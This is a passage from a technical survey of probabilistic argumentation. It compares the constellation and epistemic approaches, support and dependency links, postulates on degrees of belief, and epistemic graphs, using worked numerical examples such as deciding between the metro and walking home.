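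The meaning of the support link can therefore matter as much as its probability. With supported attacks only, b's acceptance probability equals the probability that the link is a support, which is 0.3. Adding mediated attacks lowers b's acceptance probability to 0, the same value it would have if the modeller were certain that her friend saw no support there.

Neither set of attacks fits the football match example well. With the mediated attack, a friend who wants to walk has to reject the claim that there is a match, which is absurd. With the supported attack alone, anyone who accepts that there is a match has to give up walking, which also seems too strong for a remark that only counts in favour of the metro.

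Müller and colleagues object to the deductive reading with an example that has the same structure. A newspaper quotes Clara as saying that Anne-Sophie owns a certain violin. This supports the argument that Anne-Sophie owns it, since Clara says so. Diego says that Hilary owns it. A sensible reader might accept that the newspaper quotes Clara correctly and suspend judgement about who owns the violin. The deductive reading rules this out, because anyone who accepts the argument from the newspaper must also accept the argument from Clara's word. To allow this position, Müller and colleagues consider the arguments' premises and conclusions. Accepting one argument then commits a reader to another only if all the premises of the second are among the sentences the reader already accepts, and in one version of their semantics the reader can sometimes decline the second argument even then.

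Fazzinga and colleagues show a similar effect on probabilities. In their graph, a supports b and e attacks b. They give probability 0.6 to the whole graph, 0.2 to the graph without e's attack on b, and 0.2 to the graph without e. They ask how likely the set {a, e} is to be conflict-free and to defend its members. Under the abstract reading, nothing attacks a or e, so the set meets both conditions whenever e is present, which has probability 0.8. Under the deductive reading, e's attack on b becomes a mediated attack on a. The set then meets both conditions only in the graph where e is present without that attack, so the probability falls to 0.2.

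As with attacks alone, the modeller in their framework can either assign a probability to each possible graph or multiply separate probabilities for the arguments, attacks and supports. Multiplying treats an attack and a support between the same two arguments as independent, so it can't represent the doubt about the football match. If the attack has probability 0.5 and the support 0.3, multiplying gives a probability of 0.15 to a graph where *a* both attacks and supports *b*, and raises the probability of no link from 0.2 to 0.35.

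An explicit list avoids this, but it can be long. Ten links that may each be an attack, a support or absent give 59,049 graphs, compared with 1,024 if each is only an attack or absent. If the modeller treats the ten links as independent, she needs only twenty numbers, two for each link, and can find a graph's probability by multiplying the probabilities for its links. When independence holds throughout, Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro (2019), in *Computing extensions' probabilities over probabilistic bipolar abstract argumentation frameworks*, give an algorithm for stable and admissible sets that is faster than going through every graph.

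### Stating what each argument needs

Deleting a support link is ambiguous in a way that deleting an attack is not. Polberg and Doder (2014), in *Probabilistic Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, distinguish two doubts that a modeller may have about a support from a to b. She may doubt that a provides the backing b needs, in which case deleting the link should make b unacceptable. Or she may doubt that b needs any backing from a, in which case deleting the link should leave b unaffected. The usual way of generating subgraphs can only delete the link, so it can model only one of these doubts at a time.

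Polberg and Doder start from abstract dialectical frameworks, in which every argument has an *acceptance condition*, a logical formula specifying which other arguments must be in or out for it to be in. In a graph with only attacks, the condition for each argument is that all its attackers are out. Polberg and Doder give each argument a list of possible conditions, with probabilities that sum to 1. Choosing one condition for every argument produces an ordinary framework, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices. An argument may also be missing, with a probability of its own. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

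In the football example, the condition for c is "not b". The condition for b is "not a and not c" with probability 0.5, if the match counts against the metro, and "not c" with probability 0.2, if the match is irrelevant. With the remaining probability of 0.3, the match supports taking the metro, and the modeller has to decide what support means. If she writes "a or not c", the match is reason enough to take the metro, and b has an acceptance probability of 0.3 under grounded semantics. If she writes "a and not c", the proposal to take the metro depends on the match and also requires c to be rejected. Since c requires b to be rejected, neither is accepted, and the probability for b is 0.

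She can also be unsure about the meaning. If she gives "a or not c" a probability of 0.2 and "a and not c" a probability of 0.1, b is accepted with probability 0.2. This is an advantage over a single rule for turning supports into attacks, which she would have to apply to every support in every graph.

Acceptance conditions can also describe relations that are neither attack nor support. Polberg and Doder imagine a couple planning a dinner party. Anne may be too busy, so the couple think she will come with probability 0.5. Bernard and Cecilia are caring for their sick mother, so only one of them can come, and with probability 0.5 Bernard will also stay away if Anne is there. David used to go out with Cecilia and is now with Anne. With probability 0.7 he will come unless Cecilia is there without Anne, and with probability 0.3 he will come only if Anne does.

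Under grounded semantics, the party consists of Anne, Cecilia and David with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This requires Anne to be free and Bernard to be avoiding her, which settles the conflict between him and Cecilia in Cecilia's favour. David then comes whichever condition applies to him. His more likely condition is awkward to draw with arrows, because he doesn't need Anne to be there, and her presence only cancels the effect of Cecilia's presence.

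This flexibility requires a longer list of conditions. An argument with two uncertain attackers needs four: one for each attack alone, one for both and one for neither. Polberg and Doder also assume that the choices for different arguments are independent, and they leave a version without this assumption to future work.

Li, Oren and Norman took the opposite approach in a 2013 paper and used support to relax the independence assumption. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* describes their probabilistic evidential framework as including a support relation and a special argument, η, that represents evidence. In the earlier example of two arguments that both rely on the strike, η could support the premise that there is a strike, and that premise could support each argument. Even if these three links are independent, the arguments aren't, because both lose their evidential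 support when the link from η to the premise is missing.

### When the opponent can't classify the link

All these distributions describe the modeller's uncertainty about a friend who knows what he thinks. But the friend may feel that the match is relevant to the journey without having worked out whether it is a reason for or against taking the metro. The modeller could then know exactly what the friend thinks and still be unable to label the link as an attack or a support.

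In Polberg and Hunter's experiment, people read dialogues about flu vaccines and said how the statements were related. They chose the answer "somewhat related, but can't say how" often enough that the graphs had to include it. Polberg and Hunter therefore define a *tripolar graph* (A, R, S, D), which has a set D of *dependencies* in addition to the attacks and supports. A dependency means that the person couldn't classify the link, perhaps because the task was confusing. The link may still be an attack or a support.

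The tripolar graph has no semantics of its own, so it doesn't determine which arguments a person with a dependency in their graph should accept. Polberg and Hunter use it to record people's answers and compare them. To measure how far apart two people's graphs are, they add 2 for each pair of arguments where the two people give different answers from among attack, support and no link. They add 1 where only one person reports a dependency, which puts someone who can't classify a link halfway between someone who sees an attack and someone who sees a support.

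To evaluate such a graph, they suggest replacing it with several graphs, each with a probability, in which every dependency is either an attack or a support. A graph with five dependencies becomes 32 graphs. The probabilities could come from all the participants' answers.

Assigning probabilities to the possible types of a link makes the constellation calculation possible, but it merges two kinds of doubt. In one group, half the people may be sure that the link is an attack and half that it is a support, while in another group nobody can say. With even odds on attack and support, both groups get the same distribution, although they call for different conversations. Asking a member of the first group would reveal which type they think the link is. A member of the second group would answer "I don't know", so explaining how the match affects the trains might be more useful. Borrowing the odds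 from other participants adds another problem, because the people who could classify the link may not resemble those who couldn't.

The replacement can also overstate how much the opponent has decided. Suppose the modeller thinks her friend sees the link from a to b as an attack with probability 0.4, a support with 0.2, a dependency with 0.2, and no link at all with 0.2. Dividing the dependency's 0.2 equally between attack and support gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same distribution as before. With supported attacks only, c then has an acceptance probability of 0.5 and b has 0.3. But 0.1 of each figure comes from the case where the friend sees a dependency and hasn't decided whether it is an attack or a support.

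A more cautious rule, which Polberg and Hunter don't propose, would keep the dependency in the graph and count an argument as accepted only if it is in the grounded extension whichever way the dependency turns out. The graph with the dependency then adds to the probability of a but not of b or c, so the probabilities fall to 0.4 for c and 0.2 for b. The missing 0.2 is the probability that her friend is still undecided about the journey because he can't tell how the match affects it.

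Giving a link a degree does not express uncertainty about its type. *Encoding higher-order argumentation frameworks with supports to propositional logic systems* (Tang, 2025) lets attacks and supports take values from 0 to 1, but these are degrees of truth, as in fuzzy logic. A support with a value of 0.5 is a support that partly holds, whereas someone who can't classify a link doesn't know whether it is a support at all. Epistemic graphs allow links of unknown type, but they belong to the epistemic approach, where the numbers express how strongly a person believes each argument.

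## How does the epistemic approach represent graded agreement?

Suppose the two friends now agree on the graph T → S → M ⇄ W. He knows all four arguments and recognises all four attacks, so there is no uncertainty left to represent with a distribution over subgraphs. She may still want to know how far he agrees with each argument, and the labels in, out and undecided are too coarse for that. Polberg and Hunter mention a mother who doesn't want her eight-year-old to spend the night at a friend's house, and is far more opposed to the child going alone to a heavy metal concert. Both proposals are labelled out, despite the difference in how strongly she opposes them.

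The epistemic approach distributes probability over sets of arguments and leaves the graph alone. If A is the set of all the arguments, a *belief distribution* is a function P that gives every subset of A a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers summing to 1. One can read P(X) as how far the person believes that the acceptable arguments are exactly those in X. The degree of belief in a single argument a is the total for the sets that contain it:

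P(a) = the sum of P(X) over all subsets X of A that contain a.

The friend might have this distribution, with 0 for the other twelve sets:

| Set | Probability |
|---|---|
| {T, W} | 0.4 |
| {S, W} | 0.3 |
| {T, M} | 0.2 |
| {T} | 0.1 |

T is in three of these sets, so his degree of belief in T is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Calculated the same way, his degree of belief is 0.7 in W, 0.3 in S and 0.2 in M. A person believes an argument if their degree of belief in it is above 0.5, disbelieves it if it is below 0.5, and is neutral at exactly 0.5. The friend therefore believes that most trains are running and that they should walk. Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, call the set of arguments that a person believes the *epistemic extension*, which here is {T, W}.

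The calculation doesn't use any semantics, and the attacks have not affected the numbers so far. The definition allows him to give 0.9 to both M and W.

Different distributions can also produce the same degrees of belief. In an example from Hunter, {A, B} has probability 0.6, {A} has 0.3 and the empty set has 0.1, so the degrees of belief are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. A distribution that treats A and B as independent can produce the same degrees, but it gives {A, B} a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

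### What the number measures

Hunter and Thimm wrote in 2014 that believing an argument means believing that its premises hold and that its claim follows from them. Their 2017 paper, *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, described the degree of belief as a combination of belief in the premises, in the claim and in the step between them. Someone can be sure that the evening is warm and still have a low degree of belief in W, because he thinks a warm evening is a poor reason to walk five kilometres. The single number doesn't show which part he doubts. A low number also doesn't mean that he rejects the claim, since he may want to walk for some other reason.

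Hunter illustrates the approach with two remarks about John. One friend says that John has hay fever, so a picnic in the hay field will be unpleasant for him. Another says that John has taken a homeopathic medicine, so he won't suffer. A listener who thinks that homeopathic medicine is just water might give the first argument a probability of 0.9 and the second 0. She doesn't need to add her opinion of homeopathy to the graph as a third argument. This makes the approach suitable for audiences, such as Hunter and Thimm's example of a person watching a television debate at home, who can't add arguments but can disbelieve any of them, including those that nobody on the programme attacks.

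### An attacker and its target

A *postulate* is a single condition on degrees of belief. A semantics combines several requirements, so when a person's views don't fit it, one can't immediately tell which requirement failed. Polberg and Hunter prefer postulates for this reason, and sort them into families. The preferential family concerns the two ends of an attack. For every attack from a to b:

- *rational*: if P(a) > 0.5, then P(b) ≤ 0.5
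- *strict*: if P(a) > 0.5, then P(b) < 0.5
- *protective*: if P(b) > 0.5, then P(a) < 0.5
- *coherent*: P(a) + P(b) ≤ 1

They count the coherent postulate as belonging to the value family as well, because it limits the numbers themselves. A few pairs of values show how the four differ:

| P(a), attacker | P(b), target | Rational | Strict | Protective | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | no | no | no | no |
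| 0.8 | 0.5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The rational postulate only forbids believing both an argument and an objection to it, but even this can be too strict, because the objection may be weak. A person can believe that a restaurant is noisy, think that this counts against eating there, and still believe the argument for going. The weaker *preferential* postulate allows this as long as the target has a higher degree of belief than the attacker. When two arguments attack each other, as M and W do, each would need a higher degree of belief than the other, so the preferential postulate also forbids believing both.

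Under the strict postulate, a person who believes an objection must disbelieve its target, not just be neutral about it. This is reasonable if the objection is decisive, but less reasonable for a friend who gives T a degree of 0.6 and hasn't made up his mind about the strike. The protective postulate requires a person who believes an argument to disbelieve everything that attacks it. A careful debater might accept this, but most people believe things without having settled every objection they have heard, and they break the postulate whenever they are neutral about one. *Restrained* beliefs are stricter than either, because they require disbelief in at least one of the attacker and the target in every attack, so the two can't both have a degree of 0.5.

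If the person gives no probability to any set that contains both a and b, the sets with a and the sets with b don't overlap, so the probabilities of a and b can't add up to more than 1. Someone who takes an attack to mean that the two arguments can't both be acceptable should therefore be coherent. But the friend may give 0.9 to the argument that most trains are running and 0.4 to the argument that there is a strike, because he thinks strikes usually stop only a few trains. He sees the attack as partial, so the sum of 1.3 isn't a mistake. Polberg and colleagues let people have degrees of belief in attacks as well as arguments.

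The two postulates also differ when we average several people's beliefs. The average of coherent distributions is always coherent, but the average of rational distributions can break the rational postulate. Hunter and Thimm give an example with a single attack, where one distribution assigns 1 to the attacker and 0.4 to the target, and the other assigns 0.4 and 0.8. Both are rational, but their average assigns 0.7 and 0.6, which isn't.

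A stricter version of coherence requires the two degrees to sum to exactly 1. Hunter and Thimm call such beliefs *involutary* and consider the condition too demanding. It gives all attackers of an argument the same degree of belief, however good or bad they are. If A attacks B and C, and B attacks C, all three must have degree 0.5.

### Reasons for belief and disbelief

Someone who disbelieves every argument in a graph satisfies all the postulates in the list above. The explanatory family rules this out by requiring reasons. For every argument b:

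- *discharging*: if P(b) < 0.5, then some attacker a of b has P(a) > 0.5
- *trusting*: if P(a) < 0.5 for every attacker a of b, then P(b) > 0.5

The discharging postulate requires a person who disbelieves an argument to believe at least one objection to it. The trusting postulate requires a person to believe an argument if he disbelieves every objection to it. He must therefore also believe any argument that has no objections.

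Both make sense if the graph contains everything the person knows. The listener who disbelieves the argument about homeopathy violates both if nothing in the graph attacks it, even though she has a good reason to disbelieve it. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2018), in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, give the example of a patient who keeps an embarrassing fact from the doctor. The doctor's graph leaves out that fact, so the patient seems to reject an argument for no reason. A violation therefore doesn't show that the opponent reasons badly, since the modeller's graph may be missing an argument.

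Hunter and Thimm's party example shows what one loses by insisting on these postulates. It has three arguments: Ann will go, so Bob won't; Bob will go, so Chris won't; and Chris will go, so Ann won't. Each argument attacks the next, and the last attacks the first, so the only admissible set is the empty one. A guest might still believe the first argument to degree 0.9 and each of the others to degree 0.1. These values are coherent and give a definite answer, but they aren't discharging, because the guest disbelieves both the argument about Chris and its only attacker, the argument about Bob. She presumably knows something about Chris that isn't in the graph.

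Each postulate has a variant that treats neutral attackers differently. With *guarded* beliefs, a neutral attacker can justify disbelief, which suits a person who drops a proposal as soon as there is a serious question about it. With *anticipating* beliefs, the person must believe an argument unless he believes one of its attackers. Someone who is neutral about both M and W would break the anticipating postulate twice, since he believes no attacker of either. The postulate therefore seems too strict for someone who can't decide how to get home.

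### Minimum values

The value family sets numbers directly. Beliefs are *founded* if P(a) = 1 for every unattacked argument a, and *semi-founded* if P(a) ≥ 0.5 for each of them. They are *optimistic* if every argument b satisfies

P(b) ≥ 1 − the sum of P(a) over all attackers a of b.

For an unattacked argument, the sum is 0, so optimistic beliefs are always founded. The founded postulate fits an argument whose only possible faults are already in the graph. It is much too strong for ordinary conversation, where people often leave dubious remarks unanswered. The friend outside the restaurant violates it by giving T only 0.7.

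He isn't optimistic about W either. Its only attacker, M, has a degree of 0.2, so the postulate requires W to have a degree of at least 0.8, but he gives it 0.7. The missing 0.1 is the probability he gave to {T}, in which neither plan is acceptable, perhaps because he would rather take a taxi. The optimistic postulate doesn't allow this, because it treats a lack of objections as a reason for belief.

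Beliefs that are both coherent and optimistic are *justifiable*. If an argument has one attacker, its degree must be exactly one minus the attacker's. If it has two attackers with degrees 0.3 and 0.4, its degree can range from 0.3 to 0.6. The acceptance probability of g had the same limits in the earlier example, where g had two attackers and the modeller didn't know how often they occurred together.

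The lower limit can mislead when objections overlap. Baier, Diller and colleagues (2021), in *Admissibility in Probabilistic Argumentation*, describe a vehicle with two cameras and a laser sensor. Each device can supply a reason to think there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, and each reason attacks the argument for driving on. The reasons have degrees of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 1, so an optimistic vehicle may assign a degree of 0 to driving on and 1 to stopping. But the three reasons mostly hold together, so adding their degrees counts the same obstacle several times. The probability that at least one of them holds is only 0.4, which means that the vehicle may be certain it should stop even though, with probability 0.6, nothing counts against driving on.

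The remaining value postulates mostly describe which numbers a person uses when answering. *Binary* beliefs exclude 0.5, *ternary* beliefs use only 0, 0.5 and 1, and *n-valued* beliefs use at most n different numbers. These postulates help check whether three labels would have been enough to record what somebody thinks.

### From degrees of belief to labellings

To turn beliefs into a labelling, label an argument in if its degree is above 0.5, out if it is below, and undecided if it is exactly 0.5. Polberg and Hunter show that certain combinations of postulates then match the familiar labellings exactly:

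| Postulates | Labelling |
|---|---|
| rational, discharging | conflict-free |
| protective, discharging | admissible |
| protective, strict, discharging, trusting | complete |

Under the rational postulate, accepted arguments cannot attack each other, and the discharging postulate requires every rejected argument to have an accepted attacker. The protective postulate adds defence by requiring every attacker of an accepted argument to be rejected. A person cannot be undecided about an argument that has an accepted attacker under the strict postulate, or about one whose attackers are all rejected under the trusting postulate.

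Polberg and Hunter illustrate this with a graph of five arguments. A and C attack B, C and D attack each other, D attacks E, and E attacks itself. Three of their distributions give labellings of increasing strength:

| A | B | C | D | E | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | conflict-free, not admissible |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | admissible, not complete |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | complete |

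In the first row, the person is certain of B but neutral about both of its attackers, so the protective postulate fails. In the second, he is neutral about A although nothing attacks it, so the trusting postulate fails.

The third row satisfies all four postulates in the last combination. He believes A, which has no attackers, and disbelieves B, which has two believed attackers. He believes C, whose only attacker is D, and disbelieves D because of C. E can only have the value 0.5. If he believed E, the strict postulate would require him to disbelieve it, because E attacks itself. If he disbelieved E, the discharging postulate would require a believed attacker, but E's only attackers are D and E itself, and he would disbelieve both.

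Yet these beliefs aren't coherent. A attacks B, and their degrees sum to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so at least 0.1 of the probability must be on sets that contain both. Lowering B to 0.3 would make the beliefs coherent without changing any label. A complete labelling shows which side of 0.5 each argument falls on, and coherence also requires the degrees of an attacker and its target to sum to at most 1.

Coherence doesn't guarantee a complete labelling either, even when the beliefs are ternary and founded. Hunter and Thimm state that ternary beliefs match a complete labelling exactly when they are coherent and founded, but this fails when a attacks b and b attacks c. Belief values of 1, 0 and 0 for a, b and c are ternary, coherent and founded, but the person disbelieves c even though he also disbelieves b, its only attacker.

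Converting degrees of belief to labels also loses most of the numerical information. Hunter and Thimm point out that infinitely many belief distributions give the same complete labelling, provided that it labels at least one argument in or out. An argument believed to degree 0.51 gets the same label as one believed with certainty, but a different label from one at 0.49. Whether such a small difference is meaningful depends on how the modeller got the numbers.

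### Numbers from the graph and numbers from a person

The degrees of belief discussed so far were those of a particular agent. In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, Thimm (2012) instead introduced the justifiable distributions to evaluate a graph using only the graph itself, and to get a finer result than the labels "in", "out" and "undecided".

On the metro graph, Thimm's method gives T degree 1, because nothing attacks it, and therefore gives S degree 0. The degrees of M and W must sum to 1, but M can have any degree from 0 to 1. To choose among the justifiable distributions, Thimm uses entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The one with the highest entropy gives M and W 0.5 each, which matches the grounded labelling, where both are undecided. The ones with the lowest entropy put all the probability on either {T, M} or {T, W}, the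 two stable extensions. Thimm proves that the highest entropy always gives the grounded labelling, and that the lowest gives the stable labellings whenever a graph has any.

He also averages over all the complete labellings, scoring an argument 1 when it is in, 0 when it is out and 0.5 when it is undecided. In his example, which he says isn't medically accurate, a doctor is choosing between aspirin and clopidogrel. Two trials disagree about which drug works better. Another argument says that clopidogrel costs too much, and whether cost matters is disputed. The grounded labelling leaves everything undecided, but the averages are 0.5 for aspirin and about 0.28 for clopidogrel, because clopidogrel faces the extra objection. This gives the doctor a recommendation without anyone having specified degrees of belief.

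Thimm interprets the numbers differently from the later papers. He treats 1 as in, 0 as out, and everything between them as a form of undecided, with 0.5 as the least biased. Some of his justifiable distributions match no complete labelling under his own conversion. For example, if a and b attack each other and both attack c, the degrees 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for a, b and c are justifiable. No complete labelling has a and b undecided and c out, but the degrees are sensible because c is out whichever of a and b is in.

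The two kinds of number can rank the same arguments in opposite orders. Suppose the only attack in the hay fever example is from the homeopathy argument to the argument about the unpleasant picnic. Thimm's method then assigns 1 to the first argument and 0 to the second, while the listener assigned them 0 and 0.9. These results are compatible because his method evaluates the arguments as the graph presents them, while she used what she knows about medicine. To predict what the listener will accept, a modeller needs her numbers.

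The highest-entropy distribution for the metro graph is also odd because it gives 0.25 each to {T}, {T, M}, {T, W} and {T, M, W}, and the last set contains both the metro and the walk, which attack each other. The justifiable postulate allows this set because it limits only the total probability of each argument. Baier and colleagues put their conditions on the whole distribution. One condition is that an attacker and its target have probability 0 of holding together, which implies coherence and excludes the fourth set. Baier and colleagues also criticise Thimm's claim that justifiable distributions generalise the complete semantics. When three arguments attack each other in a circle, the empty set is complete, but the distribution that puts all its probability on the empty set isn't justifiable. Thimm would give each argument 0.5. The two sides disagree about whether an undecided argument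 should have a degree of 0, because it is outside the extension, or may have 0.5.

In *Probabilities on Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, Thimm et al. avoid conflicting sets by giving probability only to whole extensions. In their example, the graph has two reasonable extensions, one in which a patient has surgery and one in which the patient takes a drug for a long time. A modeller who knows that the patient worries about scars gives the drug extension a higher probability.

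Several other methods derive the whole distribution from the graph. Potyka's *Abstract Argumentation with Markov Networks* encodes the graph as a network of random variables and gets distributions that satisfy several of the postulates. *Probabilistic Abstract Argumentation Based on SCC Decomposability* (Rienstra, Thimm and colleagues, 2018) uses the direction of the attacks to decide which arguments are independent. In its example, a man will eat meat or fish, and will drive or take a taxi. He won't drink red wine with fish or when driving. Learning that he will eat meat gives no information about how he will travel. But if we already know that he has rejected the wine, learning that he will eat meat shows that he must be driving. Degrees of belief in single arguments can't express how one belief changes given another.

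### Constraints written for the case

Each postulate applies the same rule to every attack in every graph, so it has to treat disputes with the same formal structure alike. Hunter and colleagues cite a study in which people evaluated two such disputes differently, apparently because of what they knew about each subject. One dispute was between weather forecasters, and the other was between a car salesperson and a mechanic.

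An *epistemic graph* consists of a directed graph, a label on each link, and a set of *constraints* on degrees of belief. The label + marks a positive influence, − a negative one, and * one that is neither strictly positive nor strictly negative. The constraints replace the general postulates. Each constraint compares degrees of belief, or their sums and differences, with fixed numbers, and can join such comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "if".

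Hunter and colleagues describe two passengers, Jack and Jill, who wonder whether their train will be on time. Jill is new to the line. Another passenger tells her that the train is usually a little late, and a travel app that she trusts shows it as on time. She will believe that the train will be on time as long as she believes the app more than the stranger. In the constraint language, one can write this as

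P(app) − P(stranger) > 0 → P(on time) > 0.5.

If Jill has a degree of 0.8 for the app and 0.6 for the stranger, she must believe that the train will be on time. She also believes an argument against it, so she breaks the rational postulate. It is hard to see what she has done wrong, since she has weighed a reason for the claim against a reason against it. Jack has used the same app for a long time and considers it useless. The modeller would give him different constraints, because he is sure of what the app shows but this has no effect on his other beliefs, and he relies mainly on how the journey is going.

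The label * marks influences that change direction. In another example, Mark is choosing where to apply to university. If his belief that he will get good grades is 0.2 or lower, he won't apply to his third choice, because he expects a rejection. Between 0.2 and 0.8, he will apply there. At 0.8 or higher, he won't, because he expects to get into somewhere better. Polberg and Hunter's experiment recorded dependencies where people saw a connection but couldn't say what it was. Here, the modeller knows exactly how one belief affects the other, but neither "attack" nor "support" describes the effect.

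Constraints can also reproduce the older conditions. The constraint P(a) > 0.5 → P(b) ≤ 0.5 applies the rationality condition only to the attack from a to b. For an argument that attacks itself, Hunter and colleagues suggest two constraints, that believing it implies disbelieving it and that disbelieving it implies believing it. Together they allow only a probability of 0.5, the value of E in the five-argument graph. Baier and colleagues note that all their conditions on whole distributions can also be expressed in epistemic graphs.

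If the beliefs come from a survey with a fixed scale, the modeller can limit the permitted values to those on the scale. This set must contain the sum and the difference of any two of its members whenever the result is between 0 and 1. The values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 meet this condition, but they wouldn't without 0.25, which is the difference between 0.75 and 0.5.

With this freedom, the graph no longer determines much. A modeller can draw an attack and write no constraint that uses it, or constrain two arguments that have no link. The constraint "P(a) < 0.5 or P(b) < 0.5" doesn't show which argument attacks the other. Hunter and colleagues define tests for such gaps. One checks whether the constraints exclude at least one value for a given argument. Some gaps are reasonable, because a modeller who knows little about her opponent may prefer to leave a belief open. But a modeller can predict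 from an epistemic graph only what somebody has written into it, and Hunter and colleagues leave learning the constraints from data to future work.

People may also report beliefs that break the modeller's conditions. Hunter and Thimm (2017) measure how strongly such reports conflict with the graph and give a method for reasoning with them anyway. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) deals with a similar problem in a neighbouring field, where each argument starts with a weight and a formula adjusts it for attacks and supports. It works with intervals of weights, which it compares to the probabilities that the epistemic approach permits, and it corrects systems that don't have the required properties. An interval may be easier to give than an exact number, since few people could say whether they believe in the strike to degree 0.3 or 0.35.

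Postulates and constraints don't specify how a person should change his beliefs when he learns something. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) treats this as a separate subject. It describes degrees of belief as a link between argumentation and probability, and uses the belief revision theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson to describe how a rational agent responds to new information. Suppose the friend outside the restaurant feels a few drops of rain and lowers his belief in walking from 0.7 to 0.4. If his belief in the strike stays at 0.3, coherence then allows his belief in taking the metro to be anything from 0 to 0.6, so it doesn't determine whether he changes his mind about the metro.

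## Can either approach do the work of the other?

Suppose a modeller assigns a probability of 0.3 to an argument that nothing attacks. In the constellation approach, this means that the opponent probably doesn't know the argument but accepts it if he does. If he doesn't know it, telling him should raise the probability to 1, because under grounded semantics anyone who knows an unattacked argument accepts it. In the epistemic approach, 0.3 means that he knows the argument and disbelieves it, so repeating it will probably achieve nothing.

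If 0.3 is a degree of belief, it violates the trusting and discharging postulates, because he disbelieves an argument without believing any objection to it. The same number is not evidence of a fault in his reasoning if it is an acceptance probability.

### Acceptance probabilities and the postulates

Suppose the opponent certainly knows A and B, and sees an attack from A to B with probability 0.4.

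| Graph | Probability | Accepts A | Accepts B |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the attack | 0.4 | yes | no |
| without the attack | 0.6 | yes | yes |

The acceptance probabilities are 1 for A and 0.6 for B. If we treat them as degrees of belief on the full graph, where A attacks B, they violate the rational postulate because both are above 0.5. They also violate the weaker preferential postulate because B's degree is lower than A's.

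This isn't a contradiction, because the postulates about attackers and targets apply only to someone who recognises the attack. If the opponent recognises it, he accepts A and rejects B, as those postulates require. If he doesn't, his graph doesn't contain the attack, so they don't apply. The values 1 and 0.6 are averages over these two cases.

The sum of 1.6 exceeds 1 because the average is taken over different graphs. An average of coherent beliefs about a single graph is always coherent. Under grounded semantics, the sum of the acceptance probabilities of an attacker and its target can exceed 1 by at most the probability of the graphs that contain both arguments but not the attack, which here is 0.6. If the opponent is certain to see the attack whenever he knows both arguments, the sum can't exceed 1.

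Under preferred semantics, the probabilities of the extensions can sum to more than 1 even when the graph is certain. In *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation*, Riveret and colleagues consider two arguments that attack each other and are certainly present. Each argument alone forms a preferred extension with probability 1, so the sum is 2.

Thimm et al. give probabilities to the extensions of a single fixed graph and show which postulates the resulting degrees of belief satisfy. The degrees are coherent if every set with positive probability is conflict-free. They are also founded if every such set is a complete extension, and optimistic as well if every such set is a stable extension. On the metro graph T → S → M ⇄ W, for example, a modeller might give 0.3 to {T, M} and 0.7 to {T, W}. T then has degree 1, S has 0, M has 0.3 and W has 0.7, which satisfies all three postulates.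 The friend in this model sees every attack and is undecided only between the metro and the walk.

### Two difficult opponents

Suppose the friend has heard T, the argument that most trains are still running, and rejects it without saying why. Perhaps he distrusts whoever announced it. In the epistemic approach, the modeller doesn't need to know his reason to give T a degree of 0.2 and stop requiring the trusting and discharging postulates for it.

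In the constellation approach, he accepts T in every graph that contains it, because nothing attacks it. Deleting T would be wrong, since he has heard it, so she has to add an attacker, h, to stand for the unknown reason. If h is present with probability 0.8 and always attacks T, the acceptance probability of T is 0.2, as she wanted.

But h, like L (the argument that their own line is closed), also leads him to accept S and W whenever it defeats T, so each gets an acceptance probability of 0.8. The epistemic approach is much less restrictive. If his beliefs are coherent, a degree of belief of 0.2 in T allows any degree from 0 to 0.8 in S, so he may distrust the announcement about the trains and also doubt that there is a strike. To allow for this in the constellation approach, the modeller would need to add another hidden attacker, against S.

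Suppose instead that he believes both T and S but denies that T attacks S, because he meant that decent people don't ride during a strike. The constellation approach can represent this without any addition, because the modeller can use the graph without that arrow. If she is unsure what he meant, she divides the probability between the graph with the arrow and the graph without it.

The epistemic approach lets a modeller assign her opponent a degree of belief of 0.9 in both arguments, but the fixed graph still contains the attack between them, so his beliefs violate the rational postulate. The same numbers would describe someone who sees the conflict and carelessly believes both sides. She could redraw the graph if she were certain about what he meant, or write an epistemic graph with no constraint for this attack, but neither would record how sure he is that there is no conflict.

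### Degrees of belief in attacks

Polberg and colleagues extend the epistemic approach by giving attacks their own degrees of belief. They use one distribution over sets of arguments and another over sets of attacks, and call the pair an *epistemic bidistribution*. A person's degree of belief in an attack is the total probability of the sets of attacks that contain it. It represents how far the person believes that the attacking argument counts against the attacked one.

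Their example is a listener to a political discussion on the radio. She hears three arguments:

- A1: The economy is doing badly and the rich pay too little tax, so taxes on the rich should rise.
- A2: Government statistics show that more and more rich people are moving abroad.
- A3: World Bank data suggest that the economy is improving.

A2 and A3 both count against A1. She believes A2 but doubts that it is an objection to A1. She accepts that A3 would be an objection but disbelieves A3 because she has found World Bank predictions unreliable. She can therefore still believe A1. Her degrees of belief might be, for example, 0.8 for A1, 0.9 for A2, 0.2 for A3, 0.1 for the attack from A2 and 0.9 for the attack from A3.

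The postulates now apply only to attacks that the person believes. For example, if the person's degree of belief in an attack is above 0.5, the revised rational postulate forbids them from believing both the attacking argument and its target. The listener satisfies this postulate. If the person believes every attack, the revised postulates reduce to the original ones.

She still breaks the revised trusting and discharging postulates, because she disbelieves A3 even though nothing in the graph attacks it. The extension therefore handles the friend who denies an attack, but it does not help with the friend who has an unstated reason.

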